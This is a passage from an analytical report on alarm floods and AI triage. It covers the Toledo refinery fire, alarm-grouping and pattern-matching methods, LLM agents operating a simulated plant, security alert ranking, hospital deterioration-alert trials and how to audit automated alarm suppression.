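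Every alarm in that example is true, so a classifier like those for heart monitors, which separate true alarms from false ones, would pass them all on. The operator needs to know which alarm points to the cause and which ones need action now.

### The Toledo refinery fire

On 20 September 2022, a vapour cloud caught fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo and killed two workers, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the day in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The failure involved conventional alarms rather than AI.

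The vapour came from naphtha, a flammable liquid that refineries distil from crude oil. A leak that morning had forced operators to shut down the unit that normally treated the naphtha. Late in the afternoon, the main distillation tower became unstable, and the drum that collected its naphtha began to overfill.

1. At 5:41 p.m., an operator opened a valve to send the excess naphtha to a second tower, which was handling only gas that day.
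2. As the second tower filled, an operator shelved its two high-level alarms, which means hiding them for a limited time. Naphtha overflowed through a bypass pipe into a drum that normally held fuel gas for the furnaces.
3. At 6:10, the fuel-gas drum's high-level alarm sounded. An operator radioed colleagues outside at 6:17, by which time the console had received 55 alarms in about eight minutes.
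4. The two workers tried to drain the drum as fast as they could and released naphtha onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46.
5. The valve to the second tower stayed open until 7:04.

Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console received 3,712 alarms, or about 52 every ten minutes. That is five times the usual threshold for an alarm flood, and one operator normally staffs the console. Alarms peaked on the evening shift at 281 in ten minutes, about one every two seconds.

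The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes was for high flow into the fuel-gas drum from the unit containing the second tower. It pointed to the source of the liquid, and at 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. A filter that treated constant repetition as a sign of a nuisance alarm would have suppressed one of the operators' best clues.

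The CSB names the alarm flood as one of several contributing causes. Naphtha had reached the same drum by the same route in 2019, but the refinery still relied on people to prevent an overflow. It had identified, but not installed, a control that would close the valve automatically when the second tower was too full. That control would have worked no matter how many alarms were sounding. The CSB also faults the refinery for not shutting the process down or putting it into a safe holding state. Either of these measures might have prevented the deaths, as might better alarms.

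### Why a monthly average hid the problem

The main US standard for plant alarms is the International Society of Automation's ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). It recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. In a 30-day month, 1% is 7.2 hours. As the CSB points out, those hours could all fall on one shift, so a plant could meet the target even if one operator was overloaded for most of a working day.

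The table shows the Toledo console's figures for 2022, with the ratings from BP's own guidance.

| Period | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms | BP rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% | Target |
| March | 8.1 | 1.3% | Improving |
| August (restart after a shutdown) | 15.4 | 3.9% | Improving |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% | Improving / target |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% | Challenging |

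If the other 29 days of September had all been like the 19th, the console would have been in flood for about 3% of the month, less than in August. On that measure, the month of the fire would have rated no worse than "improving", BP's middle grade.

EEMUA 191, a guide from another industry body, does cover single alarm floods. According to the CSB, it describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as likely to make the operator abandon the alarm system. Before the fire, the Toledo console spent four hours above 50 alarms per ten minutes.

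In June 2024, the CSB recommended that ISA add targets for individual alarm floods to ISA-18.2, covering their number, length, alarm count and peak rate. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) lists the recommendation's status as "Open – Acceptable Response or Alternate Response". ISA had told the agency it intended to make the change and had supplied a plan and timetable. ISA has also announced work on a third revision of the standard, but the standards seller Intertek Inform lists the 2016 edition as current.

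The refinery's owner has moved faster. *CSB Updates Status of Seven Accident Investigation Recommendation* (Coyle, 2024) reports that the company now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and that its engineers review every case where a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

### Removing repeats and grouping linked alarms

The simplest way to shrink an alarm flood is to stop the same alarm from sounding again and again. Suppose a tank alarm sounds at 80% full and the level hovers between 79% and 81%. With a deadband of five points, the alarm does not reset until the level drops below 75%, so it sounds once instead of dozens of times. A short delay before the alarm sounds or resets has a similar effect.

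The CSB concludes that fuller use of such techniques would have made the Toledo flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. Removing repeated alarms would have helped a great deal, but it would not have ended the flood. In the CSB's count, 203 different alarms sounded a total of 765 times between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m., and six of them accounted for 47% of that total. If those six had each sounded once, about 410 alarms would have remained, or 55 every ten minutes. If all 203 had sounded only once, there would still have been 27 every ten minutes, almost three times the flood threshold.

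Going further requires grouping related alarms. Engineers can write rules that replace several linked alarms with one message, or that hide alarms the equipment's state makes irrelevant, such as low-flow alarms downstream of a stopped compressor. Software can also search old records for groups of alarms that tend to occur together. *Criteria-based alarm flood pattern recognition using historical data from automated production systems* (2015) did this with records from eight industrial systems and used industry experts' assessments to check whether the alarms were causally linked.

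Rules that hide alarms depend on the plant behaving as its designers expected. The second tower at Toledo was running on gas alone, so it should have contained little liquid. A rule might reasonably hide liquid-level alarms in that mode, but it would have hidden the warning that the tower was filling with naphtha, which the operator in fact hid by hand.

### Matching a flood to an earlier one

When a plant has had hundreds of alarm floods, the current one may resemble an earlier one. To check, engineers have used sequence alignment, a method from biology that finds similar stretches in two strands of DNA. *Fast Sequence Alignment for Comparing Industrial Alarm Floods* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2015) describes a method that first removes repeating alarms and then lines up two floods so that as many alarms as possible match in order. In the paper's example with three priority levels, each match adds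 3, 4.5 or 6 points to the similarity score, depending on the alarm's priority. Skipping an alarm that appears in only one flood subtracts 1 point. Alarms that sound almost together can match even if their order differs.

Suppose a plant also used the match to suppress alarms, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Its cooling pump has stopped 20 times before, and each time a standby pump started within a minute and the plant recovered. If the standby pump fails the next time, the system could still suppress the alarms because they match the earlier stops.

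| Familiar fault | New fault | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Low cooling flow | Low cooling flow | 3 |
| High temperature | High temperature | 3 |
| High pressure | High pressure | 3 |
| (none) | **Standby pump failed to start** | −1 |
| Low drum level | Low drum level | 3 |
| Vent open | Vent open | 3 |

The first three alarms in the new flood match those in the old one, so the software replaces them with a single message, "cooling pump stopped, standby starting", and suppresses the alarms that follow. The operator therefore never sees the fourth alarm, the only one indicating that the plant must be shut down, and waits for the standby pump, which is not running.

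Checking the match again at the end would not reveal the mistake, because the new flood scores 14 points out of a possible 15. Giving the fourth alarm the highest priority would not help either, because priority raises the reward for a match, but a missing emergency alarm lowers the score by the same 1 point as a missing minor one. The fast version of the method is even less suitable, because it removes alarms that occur in only one of the floods before aligning them, so the new flood would score 15 out of 15. Removing those alarms makes sense when searching old records for similar floods, but a decision to suppress an alarm depends on the differences.

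Hu and colleagues also use a measure that would reflect the difference. It compares which alarms the two floods share, weighted by priority. Identical floods score 1, and these two would score 0.71 if the fourth alarm has the highest of the three priorities. A plant could also limit suppression to alarms that belong to the familiar pattern. The alarm for the failed standby pump would then appear next to the group message, where the operator would see it more easily than in the original flood. Neither safeguard works if a new fault sets off exactly the same alarms as an old one, for example if the pressure usually recovers in two minutes but this time keeps rising.

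Hu and colleagues tested their method on 699 alarm floods from an operating chemical plant. The longest flood they searched for contained 2,272 alarms, and comparing it with the others took about a minute instead of more than two hours. The test measured only the speed and quality of the search, and it used complete floods, whereas an operator needs the answer after the first few alarms.

### Finding the likely first cause

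Other methods try to identify the fault that caused an alarm flood. A hidden Markov model treats the fault as not directly observable and calculates which fault would most probably produce the alarms seen so far. In *Hidden Markov Model Based Approach for Diagnosing Cause of Alarm Signals* (2021), such a model took less than a second and was at least 90% accurate once it had more than three alarms. But two of the faults began with similar alarms, and the model did not reliably distinguish them with fewer than 12. At ten alarms in ten minutes, the operator would wait 12 minutes for 12 alarms. At 48 in ten minutes, the lowest rate at Toledo after the operator opened the valve, the wait would be two and a half minutes.

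*LMT* (2026) uses alarm records to learn a map of which problems tend to lead to others. In its simulated plant, trouble in the feed led to alarms in the reactor, then in the distillation column and finally in the safety system. An operator could follow the map backwards from the latest alarm to look for the original fault. However, a sensor with a tight limit can sound before one closer to the fault, so the order of alarms can differ from the order of events.

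Rare faults are a problem for any method that learns from records. The 2019 overflow at Toledo was the first known case of its kind, so a model trained before the fire would have had only one example of naphtha reaching the drum by that route.

### Tests with operators

The studies of matching and grouping used real plant records but did not measure how operators performed. Studies that measure operator performance usually take place in simulators, where nobody gets hurt if an operator makes a mistake.

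In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) asked 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had the ordinary alarms. A second had a system that filtered out non-critical alarms, and a third also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper. A fourth had all of this plus AI advice on the fault, its likely consequences and how to recover. In two scenarios without an alarm flood, the AI advice helped people react and recover faster. In the third scenario, they had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating during a flood.

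The team estimated each group's chance of success in the flood with two statistical models.

| Support in the flood scenario | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| Filtered alarms, on-screen procedures, AI advice | 31% | 45% |

Filtered alarms rank above no support in both models, and a direct comparison also showed a significant difference in error rates between the two. AI advice ranks third in one model and first in the other. Adding it made no significant difference to errors in the direct comparison, but with just over 20 people in each group, the test could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. It offers no evidence that AI advice helps during an alarm flood, when operators need help most.

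Amazu and colleagues also used operators' actions at the console, such as the number of alarms they acknowledged and displays they opened, to try to predict who would make an error. Their Bayesian network reached an AUROC of 0.93 and identified 78% of the errors. If this worked in real time, a control room could send help to an operator who was falling behind.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was given the scenario each person faced, and almost everyone succeeded in the easiest one while most failed in the flood. Based on the team's reported success rates, a predictor given only the scenario would have an AUROC of about 0.85. The most informative measure was the number of alarms over the whole test, which could include alarms caused by the errors themselves, since an error in the flood scenario meant letting the reactor get hot enough to set off a further alarm.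 The result shows that errors leave traces in the records, but it doesn't show that software can predict them before they happen.

### Language models running a simulated plant

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) let language-model agents operate a simulated plant rather than only give advice. The plant had a reactor, a distillation column and 22 alarms. The agents interpreted alarms, looked up equipment, made a plan and issued commands, such as switching to a standby pump. They could not override the eleven automatic safety functions that could stop the plant.

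When neither agents nor anyone else responded, 18 of the 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop. Three of the four language models reduced this to between five and eight when used as agents whose commands were checked before taking effect. That is close to the limit for simple interventions, because in four of the scenarios no single action the researchers tried could prevent a stop.

The type of check mattered most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops when its commands were not checked, seven when fixed rules tested whether each command was permitted and supported by evidence, and 15 when a language model judged the commands instead. A second AI is therefore not necessarily a safeguard, although all four models were small and a stronger judge might do better.

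The study compares the agents with doing nothing, so it cannot show whether they are better than a human operator. One of the other checks used an exact copy of the simulated plant to predict the effect of each command, and no real plant has such a copy. The main measure counts every stop as a failure, but at Toledo a shutdown would probably have saved two lives. An agent that learns to avoid stops is safe only if the automatic safety functions cover every serious hazard, and at Toledo no automatic function stopped the second tower from overflowing.

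### When someone else shapes the alerts

Security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks on computer networks, have an even lower base rate of real alerts than hospitals. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one centre in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. At that rate, a filter with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% would still pass on about 100 false alerts for every real one.

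Many centres use risk-based alerting, which scores each alert partly by what else is happening on the same machine. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each mean little, but all three on one computer in one day could indicate an attack. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a ranking in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, so that analysts can start at the top and work down until they run out of time. An alert scores higher if it is severe, rare or irregular, or if it belongs to a cluster of many or varied alerts. The ranking needs no training data.

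Across eight datasets, the ranking had an average AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone. The data came from one real company's network and four test networks. Uetz and colleagues also assumed that every alert takes the same time to check. Still, plants could copy their rule on rarity. It would have raised the priority of the alarm for the failed standby pump, which had not sounded in any of the previous 20 floods.

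An attacker, unlike a failing pump, can adapt to the alarm system. Someone who knows or guesses which alerts a centre ignores can try to trigger only those, or create enough harmless alerts to keep the analysts busy. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts create such blind spots when they suppress whole categories of alerts or look only at the most severe. A filter that learns from the analysts' past decisions could learn the same blind spots. The survey's 87 core studies leave gaps in the evidence on how well AI filters withstand deliberate deception, and only a few tested a system in a working centre.

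## Does AI triage improve outcomes?

Researchers have tested more systems in live use in hospitals than in security centres, but much of the hospital research also measures only accuracy. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* (Mann, Good and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 46 publications on tools that predict which ward patients will get worse. In 37, researchers only developed or tested models on old records, and just one was a randomised trial. The review found no reproducible link between using such tools and better patient outcomes. Later studies have reported fewer deaths, but some made much fairer comparisons than others.

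### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

The Epic Deterioration Index, part of the same records software as Epic's sepsis model, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of serious decline, using vital signs, test results, nursing assessments and age. At RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, when a patient's score passes 60, the software sends a message to the phones of the rapid response team, which goes to ward patients who are getting worse. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, the software withholds the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

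The group's study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in July 2026 and covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the alerts began. The hospitals activated rapid response teams in 37.5% of these patients' stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

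The odds of death fell by 24% before adjusting for risk and by 18% after, so about a quarter of the apparent benefit came from differences between the earlier and later patients. An 18% fall in the odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or one fewer death for every 30 high-risk patients.

That is still a large effect to attribute to the extra team visits. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, the teams were activated about 122 more times and about 33 fewer patients died. If the extra visits prevented all of those deaths, they prevented more than one death for every four visits. Teams may also have reached other patients sooner than before. The researchers attribute the improvement to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and messages to the teams.

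RWJBarnabas introduced the alerts in stages, with a pilot at one hospital in May 2023, tests at three more later that year and a launch across the group the following March, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This lets analysts compare hospitals that have the alerts with those still waiting, which removes the effect of anything that touches every hospital at once, such as a bad flu season. The comparison can't remove the effect of other changes that a hospital makes at about the same time, and RWJBarnabas made several. It was still moving hospitals onto Epic's records software. It also introduced a sepsis alert and a review of patient deaths, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*.

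The alerts may also have changed who counted as high-risk. If staff respond to a rising score by ordering more blood tests, the results could raise some less ill patients' scores above 60. The death rate in the high-risk group would then fall even if no more patients survived.

The rapid response teams supplied the extra staff time. Becker's reports that RWJBarnabas chose them over bedside nurses and attending doctors to limit administrative work and avoid delays, and mentions no new posts. If each visit takes 30 minutes, which is a guess, 122 more visits would take 61 hours. The effect on other patients depends on where those hours come from. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, the rapid response nurse was for some years an intensive care nurse who left the unit to answer each call. In a hospital that works this way, more alerts on the wards take nurses away from intensive care patients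 more often.

### Other evidence without randomisation

Kaiser Permanente introduced a similar programme in stages at 21 of its hospitals. It added remote nurses to check the alerts, review the records of high-risk patients and pass their findings to the local rapid response team. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found that patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days of an alert than similar patients at hospitals without the programme. The confidence interval runs from 10% to 22%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study can't separate the nurses' effect from the model's, so a hospital that bought only the software couldn't count on the same result.

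*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) came closer to randomisation by comparing patients at one academic hospital whose Epic scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical, except that only the higher-scoring group triggered alerts, which prompted nurses and doctors to follow a joint procedure. Patients just above the threshold were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need an escalation in care, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimate is imprecise (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1 points) and applies only to patients near the threshold.

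The outcome is also hard to interpret. Fewer rapid response calls counted as a success in this study, while the New Jersey hospitals wanted more of them. If a nurse and a doctor deal with an alert together, they may not need to call the team, which may be good care but is different from preventing a cardiac arrest.

### Two randomised trials in St Louis

Barnes-Jewish Hospital tested two ways of delivering alerts on its general medical wards. In one, described in *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (Bailey, Chen and colleagues, 2013), software sent a text page to the nurse manager when a patient's predicted risk was high. The predictions were good, as 10.4% of the patients who passed the risk threshold died, compared with 1.2% of the others. But the alerts made no difference to how many of the flagged patients died or went to intensive care.

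The hospital then sent the alerts to a rapid response nurse who had no other clinical duties and was told to respond within 20 minutes. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef, Chen and colleagues, 2014) tested this arrangement in 571 patients who triggered an alert. The software hid the alerts for a randomly chosen half of them from all staff.

| | Alert sent to the nurse | Alert hidden |
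|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Moved to intensive care | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Average stay | 8.4 days | 9.4 days |
| Nurse called the patient's doctor | 28.7% | 19.6% |
| New antibiotics within 24 hours | 32.2% | 42.5% |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. The nurse had time, since the trial sent alerts for only two or three new patients a day. But treatment changed little, and Kollef and colleagues could not explain why patients with hidden alerts received more antibiotics. The alerts may have had no effect because they came too early to act on. For patients who later moved to intensive care, half of the alerts came at least 27 hours before the move, when a nurse at the bedside might have found nothing to treat.

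The trial was also far too small to show a realistic effect on deaths. Its results are compatible with anything from a halving of the odds of death to a 76% increase. It would have needed about 13,600 patients to have a good chance of detecting a reduction like Kaiser's. Even without the software, staff on these wards had increased their calls to the rapid response team from 121 in 2009 to 415 in 2012, which left less for the alerts to add.

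### The CONCERN trial

CONCERN looks for signs that a nurse is worried about a patient. A worried nurse checks the patient more often than the rules require and writes more notes, sometimes before the vital signs look abnormal. The software uses these patterns to update a green, yellow or red icon every hour. Nurses and doctors see the icon on their patient list when they log in, but it does not interrupt them.

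*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomised 74 units at four hospitals in the north-eastern US. Half the units showed the icon for a year and half did not. The results, published in Nature Medicine in April 2025, cover 60,893 hospital stays.

| | With CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
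| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 36% lower risk |
| Unplanned moves to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 25% higher risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 9% shorter |

NEJM Journal Watch estimates the benefit at one fewer death per 250 patients. Rossetti and colleagues think the extra transfers to intensive care helped because patients got there while treatment could still work. A hospital whose intensive care unit is already full might not get that benefit.

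The way the trial counted deaths could exaggerate how much they fell. It counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so it left out patients who died after an unplanned move to intensive care. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths and 447 unplanned moves. They had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more moves. Even if all 58 of those extra patients had later died, they would explain less than half of the difference in deaths.

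The second concern, which is harder to quantify, is that the trial excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any serious event, including orders written during the stay. If a red icon prompts a doctor to ask a dying patient about resuscitation and the patient declines it, the trial excludes that patient and doesn't count their death in the CONCERN group. Alerts can prompt such conversations. The rapid response team in St Louis reviewed the goals of care of every patient it assessed. The CONCERN trial excluded 18,156 stays for all reasons combined, and the difference in deaths between the groups was 133, so even a small imbalance in exclusions could matter.

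CONCERN also depends on nurses having time to act on their worries. A nurse too busy for extra checks leaves much the same record as one who isn't worried, so the icon could stay green on the wards that most need help. The trial found a benefit during the staff shortages of 2020 to 2022, but that was an average over 74 units, and CONCERN could still have failed on the worst-staffed ones.

### Comparing alerts that staff acted on with those they did not

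Some studies use the same alert system for every patient and compare those whose alerts staff acted on with those whose alerts they didn't. The best-known is a study of TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The study linked clinicians' confirmation of the alert to lower mortality.

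Clinicians are more likely to confirm an alert when the sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet. Patients with obvious sepsis tend to get antibiotics sooner anyway, and staff on a quiet ward can give everyone better care. Patients with confirmed alerts could therefore do better even if the alert changed nothing. Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias, but hospital records rarely show how busy a doctor was at the time.

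*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison at a Korean university hospital. The software, DeepCARS, triggered alerts in 2,906 ward admissions in 2023. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these admissions, and 1.06% of those patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% in the other 1,497. In-hospital deaths were also less common in the group that staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours, at 1.70% compared with 2.74%. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes the software.

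The groups differed in when patients were admitted, as well as in whether the team responded. The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., 55 of the 168 hours in a week. Park and colleagues say that many patients in the group without a response were admitted outside those hours, when fewer staff were around. These patients may have had more cardiac arrests because it was night, rather than because the team didn't respond.

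Timing adds another bias, because patients who have a cardiac arrest before staff respond to the alert are counted as having had no response. Suppose 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 30 of them will have a cardiac arrest whatever staff do, 10 of them in the first six hours. After six hours, staff reassess a random 500 of the patients who have not yet had one.

- **Reassessed:** about 10 of the 20 later arrests, or 2% of 500 patients.
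- **Not reassessed:** the other 10 later arrests and all 10 early ones, or 4% of 500 patients.

The reassessment appears to have halved the risk even though it had no effect. Park and colleagues found a similar ratio. Their second group had 31 arrests, about 15 more than it would have had at the first group's rate. If about half of those 31 arrests happened before anyone could reasonably have responded, the difference between the groups would disappear.

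In the same study, outcomes were ten times worse when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours than within four. Delay may well have harmed patients, but some staff who responded late were probably reacting to the patient's collapse rather than to the alert. A randomised trial of the software is under way at several hospitals.

### Emergency departments and remote triage

Two randomised trials in the review that covers TREWS tested sepsis alerts in emergency care. In one, with 598 patients, the software flagged possible sepsis and notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent 1.6 more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. In the other, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by four minutes, from 50 to 46. The Thai hospital had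 less delay for the alert to remove. The benefit depends on which step is slow, as in LungIMPACT, where faster X-ray reports did not bring faster diagnoses.

Most of the evidence on using AI to sort emergency patients on arrival still concerns accuracy. Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, combined four studies of adults and found an AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical care or deterioration. Four studies also compared AI with another method on the same patients, and AI scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher. Ashour warns that these figures do not show that AI improves patient outcomes, or even decisions at the thresholds a department would use.

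Ashour also projected what AI triage might do in 10,000 emergency visits. It could miss 12 to 38 fewer critically ill patients, but staff could unnecessarily treat 45 to 120 more patients as urgent. A department with 200 visits a day would catch one more critical case every one to four days and have about one or two more false escalations a day. This seems worthwhile if the assumed thresholds and rates of illness are right, though the projection does not include what happens to other patients while staff deal with the false escalations.

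Remote triage, such as by telephone or video, has mostly been judged on speed. The studies Ashour reviewed reported that patients waited 15% to 40% less time for a clinical assessment and that the share who left without being seen fell by two to eight percentage points. Neither measure counts urgent callers whom the service told to wait. To find them, a service has to follow up the callers it rated as routine and look for later emergency visits and deaths. Online symptom checkers generally make the opposite error, sending too many people for care, which protects the caller but adds to the queue.

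### Does an alert need a responder with time?

The New Jersey and Kaiser results suggest that alerts work when they reach someone who is free to act on them. The trial with the nurse manager fits this idea, but the other randomised trials fit it less well.

| Study | Who received the alert | Randomised? | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Nurse manager | Yes | No difference |
| Kollef and colleagues | Rapid response nurse with no other duties | Yes | No clear difference |
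| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then the rapid response team | No | 16% lower risk |
| RWJBarnabas | Rapid response team | No | 18% lower odds |
| Rossetti and colleagues | Everyone caring for the patient | Yes | 36% lower risk |

The trial with a dedicated nurse found no clear benefit, although it was small. CONCERN found a large benefit without a dedicated responder, phone messages or any change in the rules for calling help. Another randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), met its primary outcome, also without a dedicated responder. It involved 39 physicians and 15,965 patients, and warned the physicians when a heart trace suggested a high risk of death.

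Pooling the studies does not settle whether AI triage improves outcomes. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of systems that notify someone besides the bedside nurse. Fifteen were before-and-after comparisons and only two were randomised. Among patients who reached the alert threshold, deaths were 20% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 38% lower to 5% higher. Cardiac arrests fell by 40%, based on only two before-and-after studies. The review's search ended in April 2024, so it includes neither CONCERN nor the New Jersey study.

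A responder's free time may matter less than whether the alert gives them new information while they can still act on it. The nurse in St Louis had time, but often arrived a day before the crisis. CONCERN alerted doctors to a nurse's worry, which they may not have known about, and they could order treatment themselves. But someone still has to do the extra work, and both CONCERN and the heart-trace trial relied on staff who were already looking after the patients.

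The Korean hospital's records could provide a better test. On weekdays, its rapid response team finished work at 6 p.m., but alerts continued after that. Patients whose alerts came shortly before and after 6 p.m. should be similar, so comparing their outcomes would show what the team added, provided that ward staffing did not change at the same hour.

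## How should human oversight work when time is short?

Many AI triage systems, like the one at the Korean hospital, run day and night, and staff do not have time to check every decision. A hospital therefore has to choose which decisions people check, how soon, and who can step in when the system is wrong.

### Four kinds of oversight

Suppose a filter suppresses 5,000 monitor alarms a week across several wards, and checking each one on a screen takes, at a guess, two minutes. The table compares four ways of overseeing the filter.

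| | What staff do | Time per week | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every decision | Check each alarm before the filter suppresses it | 167 hours | Any wrong suppression, in time to help | Those that a hurried reviewer waves through |
| Reviewing exceptions | Check the 10% of alarms with the least certain scores | 17 hours | Uncertain mistakes, in time to help | Confident mistakes |
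| Auditing afterwards | Check a random 300 | 10 hours | Frequent or repeated errors | Rare errors, and it comes too late for the patient |
| Authority to override or switch off | Step in when something looks wrong | Almost none until needed | Errors that someone notices | Errors that nobody notices |

Approving every decision would keep one person at a screen for almost all of the 168 hours in a week. That person would also see very few alarms that mattered, and people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare.

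*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from German breast screening for the time that checking takes and the errors it catches. The study followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use AI software, which tagged mammograms that looked clearly normal and showed a "safety net" alert if a radiologist dismissed a mammogram it had rated highly suspicious. Two radiologists read every mammogram, including the ones tagged normal.

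In the group read with AI, the software tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each, so reading them all once would take about 1,680 hours. They found 20 cancers, or one for every 84 hours of reading. The safety net alert appeared 2,233 times and led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Reading those mammograms at the median time of 99 seconds each would take about 61 hours, or 18 minutes per cancer. The average reading time was probably higher than the median, and the second radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers without the alert, but the difference is still very large.

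The 20 cancers are only those that radiologists found, so there may have been more. Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms tagged normal when at least one of them could see the software's results, and 2.3 when neither could. Automation bias would produce this difference, but the counts are small (20 and 25) and radiologists may have chosen to use the AI on easier cases.

An earlier simulation, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, supports reviewing exceptions. The AI alone was 2.6 percentage points less sensitive and 2.0 points less specific than a single radiologist. When it decided only the clear cases (63% of the total) and left the rest to the radiologist, the combination was 2.6 points more sensitive and 1.0 point more specific than the radiologist alone. But this works only if most of the software's mistakes are among its uncertain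 cases, which was not true of Ramachandran's heart-alarm model.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose the hospital checks a random 300 of the 5,000 suppressed alarms and finds none that needed action. If a share p of the suppressed alarms were misses, the chance of finding none in 300 checks would be about:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the suppressed alarms were misses. With 5,000 suppressed alarms a week, that could still mean up to about 50 misses. For any audit that finds no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks.

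| Audit | Misses found | 95% upper limit | Misses per week still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 checks in one week | 0 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 300 checks in one week | 1 | 1.6% | about 80 |
| 3,000 checks over ten weeks | 0 | 0.1% | 5 |

Combining ten weeks of results gives a much tighter limit, but only if the filter, the monitors and the patients stay the same. If a software update in the tenth week doubled the number of misses, the earlier results would partly mask the increase.

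The limit of 50 a week also holds only if the reviewer recognises every miss. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 62. The reviewer should judge each alarm by the stored heart trace or oxygen reading, not by whether treatment followed, because no nurse heard the alarm.

A random sample of alarms does not represent patients equally either. A patient with hundreds of suppressed alarms will almost certainly appear in it, while a patient with only one has a 6% chance. The hospital could also pick a few patients at random each week and check all of their suppressed alarms.

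Besides doing the random audit, reviewers can find more misses by checking extra alarms with scores close to the threshold. Suppose ten of the 5,000 suppressed alarms are misses, and eight of them are among the 500 that scored closest to the threshold. The random audit has a 46% chance of finding at least one of the ten. Checking another 150 alarms from those 500 would take five more hours and raise the chance to about 97%. The random checks are still needed because the extra ones don't cover the other 4,500 alarms, which the filter silenced with more confidence.

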